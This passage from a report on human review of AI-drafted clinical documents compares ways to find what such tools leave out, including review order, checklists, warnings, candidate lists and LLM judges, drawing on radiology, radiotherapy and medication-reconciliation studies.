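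Physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues reported omissions in only 18% of the drafted notes and hallucinations in 11.5%, and judged 94.7% free of significant errors. They judged the drafts hours after the visit, and forgetting may be one reason they found so little wrong. By contrast, every scribe tested by Anderson and colleagues left out at least 13% of the key facts on a prepared list, so most of those notes must have lacked something. But the physicians in Taylor's study may also have had a better product, simpler consultations or a less strict idea of what a note needs. Fox and colleagues note that Taylor and colleagues describe their own figures as a likely undercount.

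A pharmacist checking an AI-written discharge summary has only the record, so they can't catch a medication change that was discussed on the ward but never written down. But they can search the record at any time for exact doses and dates, which are probably the details a physician forgets first. The two reviewers are therefore likely to catch different omissions. A physician signing a scribe's note could have both advantages by reviewing it soon after the visit with the transcript at hand, although reading the whole transcript would use up much of the time the scribe had saved.

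## Deciding who looks first and where review time goes

A hospital that wants its reviewers to find omissions has to decide when they see the tool's list and which records they read in full. These decisions largely determine how many omissions remain and how long the review takes, since reading a record in full is far slower than checking the entries on a list.

### Five ways to organise a review

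The quickest arrangement is to verify only the entries in the AI output. This leaves every omission in place, so it suits only a tool that misses very little or work in which a missing item does little harm.

A reviewer can instead search each record with the tool's list in view. The reviewer then doesn't have to write down changes the tool has already found, and can verify the entries along the way. But the list may influence the search, as missing marks and false all-clears did in the studies by Alberdi, Bernstein and their colleagues.

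Another option is for the reader to search first, write down the findings and only then open the tool's list. The list can't distort a search that is already finished, although the reader may search less carefully knowing the tool's list is coming. The reader also has to settle any differences between the two lists and may be reluctant to give up their own answer.

The reader and the tool can each produce a list without seeing the other's. A second person, rather than the reader, then checks the record for every item that appears on only one list before merging them. The overlap between the lists also helps to estimate the tool's recall. This method takes more work, because one person must read every record and another must resolve the differences.

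The hospital can also have one person verify the entries and another search for what is missing. The searcher then has no list to check, so they can't assume they are done when they reach the end of it. Two people have to open each record, but the searcher may not need to be senior. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes a study of people copying clinical trial results into tables, in which omission rates were roughly 10% to 14% regardless of experience. Experience did help the radiologists who proofread reports for Shen and colleagues, so its value may depend on how much medical judgement the search requires.

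According to RSNA, Rajpurkar and Topol similarly argued in a 2025 editorial that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles, because the usual arrangement leaves radiologists "stuck between distrust and dependence". Rajpurkar acknowledged, in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, that no system could yet manage the range of tasks that a senior resident handles. Separate roles would stop the software from influencing the radiologist, but nobody would look for what the software missed in the cases it handled alone.

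### What happens when readers search first

In two experiments, Kunar compared ways of presenting marks to students with no medical training, who looked for cancers pasted into normal mammograms. Each condition had 1,000 images, 100 with a cancer. On the images with a cancer, simulated software marked the cancer correctly in 60, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in the other 20. It also marked a quarter of the normal images, so only about one marked image in five had a correct mark.

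In one experiment, students either saw the software's marks from the start or gave an answer first and could then ask to see them. When the marks were optional, students asked for them on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Most of the extra missed cancers were ones the software had marked correctly, presumably because the students never looked at the marks. A hospital that lets reviewers choose whether to open the tool's list could lose much of the tool's benefit in the same way.

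In the other experiment, the marks always appeared after the students had given a first answer, which they could then change. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the marks were there from the start, and false alarms did not increase significantly. Kunar recommends this order for all clinical settings.

The results don't fully support that recommendation for a tool that leaves things out. The improvement came from cancers on images where the software had marked the wrong place. For cancers on unmarked images, the order made no significant difference, though a modest benefit is still possible because each student saw only 20 such cases in each condition.

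It is also unclear why searching first helped with the wrongly marked images. Students spent about half a second on their second look, which is too short for another thorough search. Kunar suggests that a mark persuaded them they had overlooked something. The experiment recorded only whether they thought a cancer was present, so a student could score a hit by believing a mark on healthy tissue. If students did this, they should also have raised more false alarms on normal images. They did not, so the explanation is incomplete.

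However, students missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers when they searched before seeing the marks, compared with 6% when the marks were there from the start. Kunar suggests that they had become attached to their first answer.

Professionals can be even more reluctant to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight saw them only after recording their own. Those eight changed their answers in only 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. Some of this reluctance was sensible, because only about half of the findings the AI flagged were really there.

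The order made little difference to the final result. The radiologists missed 16% of the findings when they saw the AI's answers immediately and 17% when they answered first. Where the AI had flagged nothing, they reported a finding in 7% and 8% of cases respectively. Neither difference was significant. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on the average image, so answering first did not noticeably slow them down, though with so few radiologists the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

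Searching first may not help more partly because people search less when they expect assistance. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) had 52 non-experts look for clusters of tiny calcium specks in artificial images, and tracked the eye movements of 48 of them. Participants looked at less of each image when they knew the software's marks would follow than when they would get no marks. But they did not find significantly fewer of the targets that the software failed to mark. Clinicians reading long records might miss more by skipping pages.

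It may sometimes be better to see the tool's answer first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after working through difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before consulting it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but the AI-first group scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored almost 90%, so doctors were likely to do better the more they followed it. That reasoning doesn't apply to omissions, because a reviewer can't find a missing item by following a list that lacks it.

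The same trial shows that the doctor's answers can also influence the AI. The AI had instructions to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, which were in the same message. In a sample of cases, it listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Two lists are therefore independent only if neither the reader nor the tool can see the other's work. A medication tool that runs after a pharmacist has filed a note in the record may just repeat what the pharmacist found.

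### Hours spent and omissions left

The invented hospital has 1,000 records with 1,000 medication changes. Its tool lists 816 changes, 16 of them wrong, and omits 200 real ones. The table is based on three assumptions: checking an entry takes 15 seconds, reading a record takes three minutes, and the riskiest third of the records contains 60% of the omissions.

| What the reviewer does | Share of omissions caught in the records read | Hours | Omissions left |
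|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies the entries only | none | 3.4 | 200 |
| Reads every record with the list in view | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| Reads the riskiest third with the list in view | 50% | 17 | 140 |
| Reads every record before seeing the list | 85% | 50 | 30 |
| Reads every record before seeing the list | 60% | 50 | 80 |
| Reads the riskiest third before seeing the list | 85% | 17 | 98 |
| Reads the riskiest third before seeing the list | 60% | 17 | 128 |

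With the list in view, a reviewer finds three times as many omissions an hour in the riskiest third of records (3.6) as in the rest (1.2). The hospital can't know which records are in that third without measuring where the tool's omissions occur, but long stays and long medication lists would be reasonable places to start.

If blind readers catch 85% of the omissions, having them read only the riskiest third of the records before seeing the list is about as good as reading every record with the list in view, and takes a third of the time. But these catch rates are assumptions, and the experiments by Kunar and by Fogliato and colleagues give little reason to expect a gap as wide as 85% versus 50%. If blind readers also caught only half of the omissions, they would miss 100 even after reading every record, and would do no better than readers who saw the list first.

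The hours in the table cover only reading or verification. A blind reader also has to write down every change, not just those missing from the tool's list. Recording 850 changes at 15 seconds each would add 3.5 hours. Some of this time is saved later, because entries on both lists have already been independently checked. If the reader found 85% of the tool's 800 correct entries, 680 would match. That would leave 136 entries only on the tool's list and 170 only on the reader's, and looking up all 306 would take 1.3 hours. A reviewer who searched with the list in view would need 3.4 hours to verify its entries if they did that separately, so the total time is similar.

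How the hospital combines the lists matters as much as how it makes them. In this example, the tool found 120 changes that the reader missed. If the reader then rejected half of them, the final list would lack 90 changes instead of 30. A safer rule is to keep every item on either list unless somebody has looked it up and shown that it is wrong.

Two independent lists don't necessarily reduce omissions much. Mathes and colleagues describe an experiment by Buscemi and colleagues that compared two people extracting data independently from 30 clinical trials with one person extracting the data and another checking it. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average and resulted in significantly fewer errors overall, with a difference of 21.7%. The difference in omissions was only 6.6% and was not statistically significant. Mathes and colleagues conclude that full double extraction may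 be worthwhile only for the most important data. A hospital could similarly ask blind readers to look only for high-risk drugs such as anticoagulants and insulin.

### When people and software miss the same things

The two blind readers in the table leave 30 and 80 omissions, but both could have the same recall over all 1,000 changes. What separates them is whether they miss the same changes as the tool. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express this as:

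- share that both miss = (tool's miss rate × reader's miss rate) + covariance

The *covariance* is positive if the tool and the reader tend to miss the same items, negative if each tends to find what the other misses, and zero if their misses are unrelated. In the invented example, the tool misses 20% of the changes. If the reader misses 15% and the covariance is zero, both miss the same 3%, which is 30 changes.

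Suppose that 750 of the changes appear in a medication table within the record and the other 250 only in written notes. The tool finds everything in the table but misses 200 of the changes in the notes. Three readers could each miss 150 changes in total and still leave very different numbers:

| Where the reader's 150 misses are | Missed in the table | Missed in the notes | Missed by both reader and tool |
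|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the notes | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| Spread evenly | about 112 | about 38 | 30 |
| Mostly in the table | 140 | 10 | 8 |

The best person to pair with this tool reads the notes carefully, even if they get bored and skip lines in the table. Testing each reader's overall recall would not identify that person, because all three score 85%.

Having the reader search before seeing the tool's list removes only one cause of shared misses, the list's influence on the reader. An ambiguous sentence can still cause both the reader and the tool to miss the same thing. Strigini and colleagues give a hypothetical example with easy and difficult mammograms, in which readers depend on the software much more for the difficult ones. Making the software ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer lowers the share of cancers that readers miss from 18.9% to only 18.7%. The same improvement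 on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are only a tenth of the total. Likewise, a hospital choosing where to spend reviewers' time should look for places where the tool fails and a person would succeed.

People seem to make somewhat different mistakes from AI models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues compared the answers of 416 people and two AI models to 3,957 questions on topics such as facts, reasoning and the safety of AI behaviour. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors. Without help, groups of three people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong.

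When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet first, that figure fell to 20.6%. With a different kind of help from Google's Gemini, people's accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points in either case, so the average alone would not have shown that people were correcting far fewer of the model's errors. The team did not design these comparisons to establish cause, and the questions were not clinical, but the results still support hiding the tool's output during the first search.

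Shi and colleagues also tried to combine the human and AI answers afterwards by choosing whichever seemed more likely to be right. On average, even the best methods did slightly worse than using only the human's answers or only the AI's, whichever were better. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why this is difficult. A team that chooses between answers according to confidence can do better than its best member only if the members' errors are not too strongly correlated. Merging a human's list with an AI's is easier because a reviewer can check each disputed item against the source instead of guessing which list is better. Every item that only the human or only the AI found is therefore potentially useful.

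Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, looked for complementary human and AI errors in a clinical task. Three small language models and a research assistant each filled in 185 fields per report for 49 ultrasound reports from patients assessed for endometriosis, in which tissue similar to the womb lining grows elsewhere. The best model got 86.0% of the fields right and the research assistant got 98.4%. The model did best on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), and worse on free text (80.0%) and categories (77.3%), where it often left out information or chose the wrong term. The research assistant rarely misunderstood a report but sometimes broke the data-entry rules, for example by failing to split a measurement across three fields.

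The team suggests letting software check dates and numbers against fixed rules while people review the text and categories. This is sensible but would save little work here, since 176 of the 185 fields are text or categories. The study also doesn't show how often the model and the assistant got the same field wrong, which determines the covariance. Different kinds of error make a large overlap less likely but don't rule it out. The models were small enough to run on one computer, and larger ones may have different weaknesses.

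### When checking a sample of entries is enough

If a tool's entries are nearly always right, a hospital might check only some of them and spend the time it saves on reading records. Whether this pays depends on how many errors each activity finds in an hour:

- wrong entries found = entries checked per hour × share that are wrong
- omissions found = records read per hour × omissions per record × share caught

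In the running example, verification finds 4.7 wrong entries an hour, and reading the riskiest third with the list in view finds 3.6 omissions an hour. Verification is therefore the better use of the first 3.4 hours, after which it finds no more errors.

Checking only 200 of the 816 entries would save about 2.6 hours, enough to read 51 of the riskiest records and find about nine omissions. But it would also leave about 12 wrong entries in place, which is a bad trade, especially as the doctors working with Asgari and colleagues rated hallucinations as major errors much more often than omissions. If the tool had only two wrong entries, checking 200 would probably miss one or both, and finding the nine omissions would be worth more. At these reading speeds and catch rates, the break-even precision is about 98.5%. A blind reader who caught 85% of the omissions would lower it to about 97.5%, because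 they would find more omissions in the same time.

A sample must be large enough to show that precision is that high. If reviewers check 150 entries and find nothing wrong, the true share of wrong entries could still be as high as about 2%. They would need about 600 clean entries to lower that limit to 0.5%.

One group of entries can also be much less accurate than the overall figure. For example, 12 of the 16 wrong entries might be among 50 taken from scanned letters, and the other four among the remaining 766. Precision would then be 76% for the scanned letters and 99.5% for everything else. Checking all 50 entries from the letters would take less than 13 minutes and find three-quarters of the wrong entries. A random sample of 200 would include about 12 of those 50 entries and find about three of their 12 errors. The hospital could reasonably check every entry from a scanned letter and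 sample the rest.

Errors may also be concentrated in a few records. Li and colleagues found that the model with the highest average accuracy still got fewer than 65% of the fields right in some reports, often because the format was unusual or the report contained many negative findings. They warn that reviewers used to occasional errors may overlook a report in which a third of the fields are wrong. A reviewer who finds several wrong entries in one record should stop sampling and read the whole record.

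Sampling is unsuitable for entries that are rarely wrong but dangerous when they are. If one entry in the whole list wrongly says that a patient has stopped an anticoagulant, a sample of 200 has only about a one in four chance of including it. The hospital should check every entry about such drugs, whatever the tool's average precision. Checking 100 such entries would take 25 minutes.

### When to do the work by hand

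Sometimes the tool's list isn't worth using at all. A reviewer who must read every record anyway has already spent most of the time that the tool could have saved. The remaining question is whether the finished list is more complete with the tool or without it:

- share missing after review = (1 − tool's recall) × (1 − catch rate)
- share missing after manual work = 1 − reader's recall without the tool

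If the tool's recall is 80% and reviewers catch half of its omissions, 10% of the changes are still missing after review. A reader working alone with a recall of 85% would miss 15%, so the tool helps. It would stop helping if reviewers caught fewer than a quarter of its omissions. If its recall were 50%, reviewers would have to catch 70% of the omissions to match manual work.

The ultrasound study is a realistic example of a task that may be better done by hand. The best model got 14.0% of the fields wrong, while the research assistant got 1.6% wrong. To match the assistant's accuracy, a reviewer correcting the model's drafts would have to catch almost nine in ten of its errors and introduce no new ones. The radiologists who proofread reports for Shen and colleagues found fewer than two-thirds of the omissions, and the physicians who reviewed messages for Biro and colleagues found about a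 third of the planted faults. Correcting the drafts might well be faster than filling in the fields from scratch, but the data would probably be less accurate.

Manual review also makes sense when the records are short. If each takes 30 seconds to read, 1,000 records take just over eight hours, and a list of the tool's findings saves little time. The case for manual review is strongest when nobody has measured the tool's recall and a missed item could kill someone. The hospital can still run the tool in the background, compare its list with the finished manual one, and look up anything that only the tool found. This recovers some of the items the reader missed without letting the tool influence the reading.

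## Designing the screen and the checklist so that gaps can be found

Reviewers who work from a tool's draft need a more specific question than "Is anything missing?" They can look up the answer to a question such as "What happened to this patient's warfarin?", and a fixed list of such questions lets them tell when they have finished.

### A discharge medication list, worked through

A hypothetical patient is admitted to hospital taking ramipril, metformin, atorvastatin and warfarin, an anticoagulant. The ward raises the dose of ramipril, stops metformin, continues atorvastatin and replaces warfarin with apixaban, another anticoagulant. The AI-drafted discharge summary correctly reports the first three decisions and the start of apixaban, but leaves out that warfarin was stopped. A pharmacist who checks only those four entries will find no errors, yet a patient who takes both anticoagulants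 at home could have a serious bleed.

The pharmacist can find this by working in the other direction, from the source to the draft. They go down the list of drugs the patient was taking on admission and give each one a status:

| Drug on admission | Entry in the draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ramipril 2.5 mg | Dose raised to 5 mg | Changed |
| Metformin | Stopped | Stopped |
| Atorvastatin | Continued | Continued |
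| Warfarin | None | Unaccounted for |

If a drug is unaccounted for, the pharmacist goes back to the record to find out what happened to it. They then do the same for drugs started on the ward. If the patient had prednisolone, a steroid, from the second day and the draft doesn't mention it, the pharmacist has to find out whether the course has finished or should continue at home. Finally, they compare the allergies in the record with those in the draft. If the record lists none, somebody needs to find out whether the patient has no allergies or nobody asked.

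Most of this check is quick, because the two lists can sit side by side and only the unaccounted-for drugs need a search. But it can't find anything missing from the admission list, such as a herbal remedy the patient never mentioned. The admission list should also come from somewhere other than the tool, because the same software might leave warfarin off both lists.

### Trials of checklists

The closest test of this approach comes from radiotherapy. In *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) describe a checklist for reviewing the output of a program that plans radiation treatment. They had already studied how the program could fail and included those failures in the list. Eight physicists reviewed ten plans, five of which contained planted errors, in their usual way and found 27 of the 40 errors (68%).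 Two weeks later they reviewed ten more plans with the checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%). They detected 25% of the doses set too high or too low without the checklist and 75% with it.

The physicists all used the checklist second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The team then randomly assigned trainee physicists to work with or without a checklist. Those without it found 21 of 40 errors (53%) and those with it found 21 of 30 (70%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper also gives an average of 2.9 errors found per trainee without the checklist, which would make 58%. The checklist group was smaller because some trainees dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent.

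The checklist originally had 90 items, and most of the physicists complained about its length. Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18 by removing items that duplicated normal practice and keeping those about the program's own failures. Participants reported that reviews took no longer with a checklist than without one. But the checklist couldn't replace knowledge. One planted error was a plan that failed to deliver the intended dose to the whole target area. All the physicists with the checklist found it, but only one of the six trainees did.

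Most of the planted errors were wrong settings, such as treating the wrong side of the body. The trial is therefore good evidence for a short checklist tailored to one tool, but only indirect evidence that such a checklist helps people find omissions.

Checklists have had mixed results in studies of missed findings on medical images. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, randomly assigned 40 students to read chest X-rays with or without a checklist of anatomical areas, pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses. On the 13 X-rays that showed several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50% of the abnormalities and students without it found 42%, a difference of about three abnormalities per student. The study found no significant difference on X-rays with a single abnormality, but it included only three of those.

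More experienced readers may gain less from a checklist because they already have a way of searching. In Berbaum, Franken and colleagues' *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006), 20 readers used a checklist on 57 chest X-rays. They scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Readers in an earlier study, who described their search aloud while looking at the same X-rays, scored 0.75. The team suggests that the imposed checklist fitted less well with the readers' own search habits. No group read in the ordinary way, so the study doesn't show that the checklist made anyone worse than usual.

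Those readers also had to look away from the image to use the list. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) avoided that problem by using a spoken checklist in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays with and without an added lung nodule. The nodule still made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities, the effect the checklist was supposed to prevent.

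Results from everyday hospital work are also inconsistent. Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues introduced a checklist for trainee radiologists reporting CT scans of the face (*Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don't Teach*, 2012). According to AuntMinnie's *Checklist structured reporting macros don't benefit radiology residents*, the rate of missed abnormalities rose from 16% to 27% in one of the two training programmes, and the team found no benefit overall. Not all the trainees used the checklist, and differences in trainees or patients before and after its introduction could have affected the results. By contrast, Radiology Business reported a Mayo Clinic study in which a template halved the proportion of trainees' reports on head and neck artery scans that needed revision. But supervisors can revise only what they notice, and some revisions may have concerned wording.

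In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) had 14 radiographers read five sets of X-rays with AI assistance, then reread them with both the AI and a checklist. Eleven scored the same the second time and three did worse. The team had chosen only images that the AI got right, so the study couldn't show whether the checklist helps people find what AI misses.

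A checklist seems most likely to help when it covers the known failures of a particular tool or when the reviewer is inexperienced. Reviewers also need to be able to consult the source while they use the checklist. Kok and colleagues cite work by Sibbald and colleagues in which checking a diagnosis against a list improved accuracy only if people could re-examine the patient information.

### What a checklist leaves out

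A checklist can make reviewers less likely to think of anything it omits, as the shortened fault trees did for car failures. In the study by Kok and colleagues, seven of the 20 students who used the checklist called it incomplete and warned that it might mislead a reader. For example, a reader who checks an item labelled "rib fractures" may forget to look for other problems with the ribs.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested this risk by asking 90 medical students to diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness. Some students had a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right answer for only three of the patients. Others had no list but wrote down every diagnosis they considered, and a control group gave only a final answer.

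| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 59 |
| Wrote down possible diagnoses | 53% | 65 |
| List that included the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| List that did not include it | 43% | 68 |

The drop from 49% to 43% was not statistically significant, and the study is too small to rule out a moderate loss or a small gain. The rise in confidence is better established. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were no more accurate than the control group but felt surer of their answers, even though the researchers had told them the list might not contain it. Writing down the possibilities may explain part of the rise, since it seemed to increase confidence by itself.

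If the drop in accuracy is real, a list would still do more good than harm as long as it contained the right diagnosis in more than about one case in five. A medication checklist should contain the relevant item much more often than that. But the harm would fall on unusual items missing from the list, which reviewers are already likely to miss because they are rare. Ending the checklist with an open question is a sensible precaution, although it probably won't help much. The instruction to write down possible diagnoses was a similar prompt, and it produced no significant improvement. Adding an item whenever somebody discovers a new kind of omission is likely to help more, provided the list stays short enough to use.

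### Fields for "looked for, none found"

A form with fixed fields makes some omissions visible, since an empty allergy field shows that someone still needs to fill it in. Reviewers need a way to record that they looked and found nothing. Otherwise, nobody can tell from an empty field whether anyone looked.

*Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a small study of brain tumour scans, compared such a form with ordinary free-text reports. Twelve of 17 tumour features were each left out of between 7% and 46% of the free-text reports, and the form ensured that the reader addressed them. These gaps were not necessarily missed findings, since a radiologist may find something normal and not mention it. The expert who filled in the form still missed another tumour, an aneurysm and a small stroke, although it had fields covering all three. The form also had no field for tumour texture, which the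 free-text reports described more clearly.

A completed field therefore doesn't prove that anyone searched properly. Designers can at least avoid setting the field to "none found" by default. They could also ask reviewers to name the documents they checked, which would make it harder to complete the field without looking.

The tool itself should not enter "none found" either, judging by Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*. They asked 152 people without medical training to look for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which had one. Simulated software flagged 20 of the cancers and missed the other 10. It also flagged 90 of the 270 normal images. Each of four groups saw different messages beside the images:

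| Flagged images | Other images |
|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | No message |
| "Cancer Likely" | No message |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers when every image carried a message, and the difference between their miss rates for unflagged and flagged cancers was larger. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers overall, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The more tentative word "likely" did not reduce misses. Patterson and Kunar ran the four groups as separate experiments and had no group without messages, so the comparison is less secure than a single randomised trial. But the result fits what happened when the sham AI in Bernstein and colleagues' study wrongly labelled X-rays normal.

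On a discharge summary, the equivalent of "Cancer Absent" would be the tool writing "No known allergies" when it had only found no allergy in the documents it searched. It would be safer for the tool to leave the field empty until a person has checked, or to state what it did, as in "No allergy found in the 14 documents searched".

### Choosing from a pool of candidates

Reviewers can judge an item they are shown more easily than they can think of one that is missing, so a screen can show them candidates that the tool evaluated but did not list. For medications, these might include any other drug named in the record, or any candidate that scored below the tool's cut-off.

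At the invented hospital, a lower cut-off would make the tool produce 334 more entries, of which 120 are real changes. A pharmacist who judged each entry correctly in 15 seconds would find all 120 in 1.4 hours, or about 86 an hour, compared with 3.6 an hour from reading the riskiest third of the records with the list in view. Real pharmacists would make some mistakes, but they could make many and still find more changes per hour this way. The extra entries can appear separately from the main list, so that users don't come to distrust the main list. The pharmacist should have to accept or reject each extra entry, since people in Kunar's experiments often didn't ask for marks when they were optional.

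The pool would still lack 80 of the 200 omissions, so it can't replace reading. *DIAGRAMS* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a pool can miss. The paper's software proposes which parts of a chart, map or diagram someone needs to look at to answer a question, and a reviewer corrects the selection. The proposals had a precision of 85% and a recall of 75%. Reviewers added 16,964 missing regions, of which they picked 80% from regions already marked in the data and had to draw the other 20%. The share they had to draw was 2.5% for one set of charts and 57% for circuit diagrams.

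These figures may overstate how complete the pool was. The study treats the reviewers' final selection as correct, so it doesn't count a region they overlooked as missing. Reviewers were probably more likely to overlook regions that weren't already marked. The study also didn't compare people working with and without a pool, so it can't show how much the pool helped.

### Showing where people have looked

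The screen could also show reviewers which parts of the source they have not yet examined. There is good reason to expect this to work. In one study of lung cancer screening, radiologists never looked directly at about a third of the nodules they missed. People also have a poor memory for where they have looked. In one experiment, people who had just examined a scene for three seconds were no better at marking where they had looked than at guessing where somebody else had.

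Two teams used eye-tracking in 2017 to show people which areas they had looked at during a search, and neither found a reliable benefit. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, ran six experiments in which 109 people searched pictures for a small, faint shape. In some experiments, people could press a key to tint the areas they had or had not looked at. In another, a grey cover hid each area until they looked there, which slowed them down but did not make them more accurate.

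Only one of the six experiments showed an improvement. After people answered, a reminder showed them the 10 areas, out of 24, that they had looked at the least, and they could change their answer. Their score (the share of targets found minus the share of false alarms) was 79%, compared with 66% without the reminder. But when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with more frequent targets, the scores were 84% and 85%. In the first experiment, the reminder included the target's location in only about 8% of the pictures that contained a target, so it could hardly have helped by revealing areas that people had skipped. Drew and Williams concluded that the improvement was probably due to chance.

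Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, tested 369 students on searches in which one picture in ten contained a target. Some looked for the character Waldo in crowded scenes, and others for a T among Ls.

| Search and display | Targets found without the display | Targets found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Waldo; grey cover lifted where people looked | 65% | 76% |
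| Waldo; areas turned grey after people looked | 66% | 53% |
| Waldo; grey cover lifted automatically, area by area | 71% | 59% |
| Letter T; grey cover lifted where people looked | 35% | 37% |
| Letter T; areas turned grey after people looked | 35% | 32% |

After allowing for false alarms, Peltier and Becker found a significant improvement in the first row, significant harm in the next two and no significant effect with the letters. When areas turned grey after viewing, people gave up on pictures without Waldo after 19 seconds instead of 30. They also returned less often to areas they had already seen. Peltier and Becker suspect that people examined only part of an area before it turned grey, then treated it as finished.

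A display of this kind also can't help someone who looks straight at the target and fails to recognise it. Both problems could affect software that ticks off each document a clinician has opened or shows a bar for the share of the record reviewed. A pharmacist who skimmed a letter and overlooked a stopped anticoagulant would have less reason to reread the letter once it was ticked off. A list of unopened documents might still be useful, because an unopened letter is a more definite gap than an unviewed patch of a picture, but the software shouldn't treat a document as checked just because someone has opened it.

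Showing which documents the tool has read is more promising, because the reviewer has no other way of knowing. Some tools, like the AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested, have no access to the patient record. A screen might show that the tool did not read two scanned letters or any of the nursing notes, and the pharmacist could then read those in full.

The eye-tracking experiments neither support nor contradict this, because they concerned people's own searches. Reviewers may assume they can safely skip the documents the tool did read, much as mammogram readers were reassured by unmarked images. It may be better to highlight the unread documents and put no ticks beside the others.

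### General and specific warnings

Many products carry a notice that their output may be incomplete. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested how much such warnings change what people do. In each of three experiments, about 40 people without medical training searched mammograms with the help of simulated marks. The marks were as accurate as those in Kunar's experiments on when to show marks. Half the participants received a message about the marks' benefits, and the other half received one about their risks.

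A mild warning that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer made no difference. Kunar and Watson then told people that the marks were often wrong, and added "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". When half the images contained a cancer, there was weak evidence that people given this warning missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, the warning did not reduce misses. It reduced false alarms in both cases.

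Even the strong warning had no detectable effect on cancers that the software had left unmarked, which are the ones most like omissions from a list. The comparison may also overstate the warning's benefit, because the other group had instructions to use the marks, and that encouragement could account for some of the difference. The warning is also impractical, since a hospital is unlikely to buy a tool and then tell its staff to ignore it.

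A general warning that a list may be incomplete gives the reviewer nothing in particular to do, but a specific one can show them where to look and what to look for. For example, if the hospital knew that everything its medication tool missed was in written notes, the screen could display this above the list, open the notes beside it and show the pharmacist the question "Which drugs do these notes show as started, stopped or changed?"

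The best support for specific warnings is the radiotherapy checklist, which turned the program's known failures into items to check. Kunar and Watson also recommend teaching people the circumstances in which the marks are wrong. Neither study compared specific warnings with general ones, so the advantage of specific warnings is likely but unproven. Training alone may not reach everyone, since only 29% of the trainee physicists in the radiotherapy study reported going through all the material. Reviewers are more likely to see a warning that appears on the screen when they need it.

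Like any checklist, a specific warning draws attention away from whatever it doesn't mention. If an update made the tool better at reading notes but worse at reading tables, pharmacists following the old warning would look in the wrong place. The hospital would need to measure the tool's omissions again after each update and rewrite the warning to match.

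## Using a second automated pass to suggest missing items

A warning that the tool misses drugs in written notes still leaves the pharmacist to find them. A second program can help by comparing the tool's main list with the record and producing a separate list of possible omissions, leaving the main list unchanged. For the patient whose draft left out the stopped warfarin, the second list might include "Warfarin: taken on admission, not mentioned in the draft", with a link to the admission record. The pharmacist then accepts or rejects each suggestion.

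The main list needs high precision because a wrong entry may end up in the patient's record. The second list can include many doubtful items because a wrong suggestion takes only the time needed to reject it. Lowering the original tool's cut-off also produces extra candidates, but only from items it had already identified, whereas a separate pass can find items the tool missed entirely.

A second automated pass turns part of the search for missing items into verification, because the reviewer can look up each suggestion. Some searching remains, because the second program will miss things too.

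### Asking a model whether anything is missing

The simplest second pass is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. Fox and colleagues tested such judges by taking notes they had checked against the transcripts and making copies with one error each. The main test used 293 copies that lacked a fact, 202 that had an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes.

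The team tested eight versions of the judge, which differed in what they had to check, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether they answered once or eight times. The team measured how often each version rated a faulty note below its clean original, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

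Even those figures overstate how well the judges would perform in a hospital, which never has the clean original for comparison. When judging single notes, the two most sensitive versions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones.

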